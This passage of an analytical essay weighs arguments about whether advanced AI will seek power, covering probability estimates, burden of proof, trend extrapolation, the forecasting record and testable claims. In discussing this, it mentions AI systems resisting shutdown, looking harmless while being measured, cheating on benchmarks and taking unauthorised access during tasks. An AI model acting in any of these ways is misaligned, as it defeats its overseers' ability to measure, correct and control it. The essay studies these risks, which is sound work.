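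Third, the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. Someone might build a power-seeking system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a system that does not meet Carlsmith's definition might seek power anyway. The product of the premises' probabilities is therefore a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe. If the product is 5 per cent, and catastrophe has a 2 per cent chance of happening when at least one premise is false, the total probability is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02, or about 7 per cent.

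Carlsmith had two more general doubts. The whole picture seemed "a very specific way things could go", and such visions of the future are usually wrong, often in ways nobody discussed beforehand. Also, most of the people Carlsmith discussed these issues with were already worried about them. Carlsmith tried to allow for both doubts in the estimates, but only roughly, and asked readers to treat the numbers as very tentative.

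### Whether dismissing a concern needs more evidence than raising it

If nobody can be confident either way, it matters which side has to prove its case. Krueger's *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* recommends that AI researchers behave as if AI systems tend to become more rational as they become more capable, until they have overwhelming evidence that this is not a concern. A commenter on the post also wanted strong evidence before anyone set this thesis aside. The commenter did not believe the thesis, but thought it was not obviously false.

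The commenter added that there must be some reason to connect a concern with a technology. Before the first atomic bomb test, it would have made no sense to demand proof that the bomb would not turn into a rational agent. AI gives more reason for this concern because the intelligent things we know, such as people, are more strategic and goal-directed than unintelligent things.

Price (2023) defends a general version of this view in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency departments admit many patients who turn out not to be having heart attacks, because sending home someone who is having one could be fatal. Criminal courts are biased the other way, toward acquittal, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one.

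Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that cold weather could make its seals fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while the engineers the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about one in 100.

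One objection is that anyone could then block anything by describing a terrible enough outcome. Price thinks this is a reasonable point about tiny probabilities but irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities experts give there are far from tiny. That answer is only as reliable as the experts' estimates, which come from arguments like those of Carlsmith and others. Still, argument uncertainty makes it hard to lower those estimates enough for the objection to apply.

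Price is right about when to investigate a risk, but the asymmetry applies to what we should do, not to what we should believe. A doctor may keep a patient with chest pain in hospital overnight while thinking indigestion much more likely than a heart attack. The claim that advanced AI will probably seek power needs as much evidence as the claim that it probably won't.

The evidence needed also depends on the cost of the response. Suppose a fault in an AI system would cause $10 billion of harm, and a $1 million test would find it in time. The test is worth running if the chance of the fault is above one in 10,000. Cancelling the system would cost $2 billion, so it is worthwhile only if the chance is above 20 per cent. People who agree that the chance is 1 per cent should therefore run the test but not cancel the system.

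### Trends against thought experiments

Hägele and colleagues measured how errors change as models grow, hoping to learn about future systems. The error of language models tends to follow a power law, which means that multiplying a model's size by a given factor reduces the error by the same proportion each time. Hägele and colleagues fitted separate power laws to bias (the systematic part of error) and variance (the variable part) to find out which would dominate in very large models.

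Suppose that each thousandfold increase in size divides squared bias by 16 and variance by 4:

| Relative size | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0016 | 0.0063 | 0.8 |

Researchers who had measured only the two smaller models could predict the third row by assuming the trend would continue. One of the study's researchers told critics that trends like this often hold from toy systems to highly capable models, and expected them to predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. The critics thought that failures caused by a small model's lack of ability are almost no evidence of what a superintelligent system would try to do. They also pointed out that a deceptive system could look harmless, and even erratic, while anyone was measuring it.

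Extrapolating from measurements of existing AI systems is reasonable when the thing measured stays the same and conditions change gradually. Thought experiments, by contrast, rarely produce a number, and nothing corrects them when they go wrong. But a trend cannot include the effects of a change that none of the measured systems has gone through, such as gaining the ability to recognise tests or to stop people from switching them off. The effect of model size on error-incoherence also differed between experiments, so there is no single trend to extend.

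Trends are a better guide than thought experiments to error rates on familiar kinds of task. Neither method justifies much confidence about what a system would do once nobody could stop it, but thought experiments at least address that question and can suggest what to measure. Omohundro, for example, described machines that resist being switched off, years before anyone had a system on which to test the idea.

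### The record of AI forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts of AI capability with what happened. The general public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and the things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

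The table includes two of Todd's own forecasts, for a mathematics benchmark and a programming benchmark:

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
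| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd blames some of these errors on doubt about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, and extending the new trend would have been more accurate. This supports the hot mess researcher's confidence in trends, at least for capability. But forecasters were not too cautious about everything, since most correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now.

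Some forecasts predicted faster AI progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI becoming superintelligent within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both worked on the scenario, found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75 per cent. They also found an error in their published graph of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Progress was at 66 per cent of the pace shown on that graph, but at 104 per cent of the pace that their model should have given. Argument uncertainty has to cover errors like this as well as deep mistakes in theory.

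Earlier forecasters often expected too much. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference on AI thought that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts' dates varied as widely as non-experts', and more than a third of the predictions put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. An analyst therefore can't correct today's forecasts just by assuming that people always expect too much or always expect too little.

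Todd's results also contain fewer independent tests than forecasts, because an unexpected speed-up in progress can make forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue all too low.

More importantly for risk analysis, these results test forecasts of capability, not motives. Someone who correctly predicted that a model would score 94 per cent on a mathematics benchmark could still be wrong about whether it would cheat to reach that score. Armstrong and colleagues cite research showing that experts judge best when they repeat similar tasks and get quick feedback. Benchmark forecasters get a score within months, but someone who predicts what a superintelligent system will want may get no feedback until such a system exists.

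The record weakens the reassuring view that the abilities a dangerous system would need must be decades away. Forecasters could also start to build a record on behaviour by predicting, before a company releases a model, how often it will cheat in a fixed set of scenarios. Gray Swan measured very different cheating rates for different models, so these predictions could easily be wrong, which makes them a useful test.

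### What a well-stated claim contains

Armstrong and colleagues recommend turning even philosophical arguments into the most reasonable testable prediction. For example, the philosopher John Lucas argued that AI is impossible because no machine could recognise the truth of certain statements about itself. They reduce this to the prediction that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI, which is weaker than Lucas's claim but can be tested.

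"Advanced AI will seek power" needs similar treatment. A version that people could test might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | Agents that a named company trains with reinforcement learning for week-long tasks and releases in the next two years, without special training against taking unauthorised access |
| Prediction | When extra access would help with a task, the agents will take it without permission in at least 1 per cent of runs |
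| Assumptions | The agents pursue a task steadily for days, and their training rewards results without checking how they got them |
| Evidence | Earlier agents from the same company did this in tests and in at least one real incident |
| What would overturn it | No unauthorised access in 1,000 varied and independent runs that the agents cannot distinguish from real work |

If the true rate were 1 per cent or more, the chance of seeing no cases in 1,000 independent runs would be less than one in 20,000. Finding none would therefore be strong evidence against the claim, as long as the agents couldn't recognise the tests.

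Nobody can run such a test on a superintelligent system yet, but someone making a claim about one can say which results from earlier systems would change their mind. For example, a person who expects power-seeking to grow with capability could agree in advance to become less confident if the rate of unauthorised access fell over three successive generations of models, including when the models could not recognise that they were being tested.
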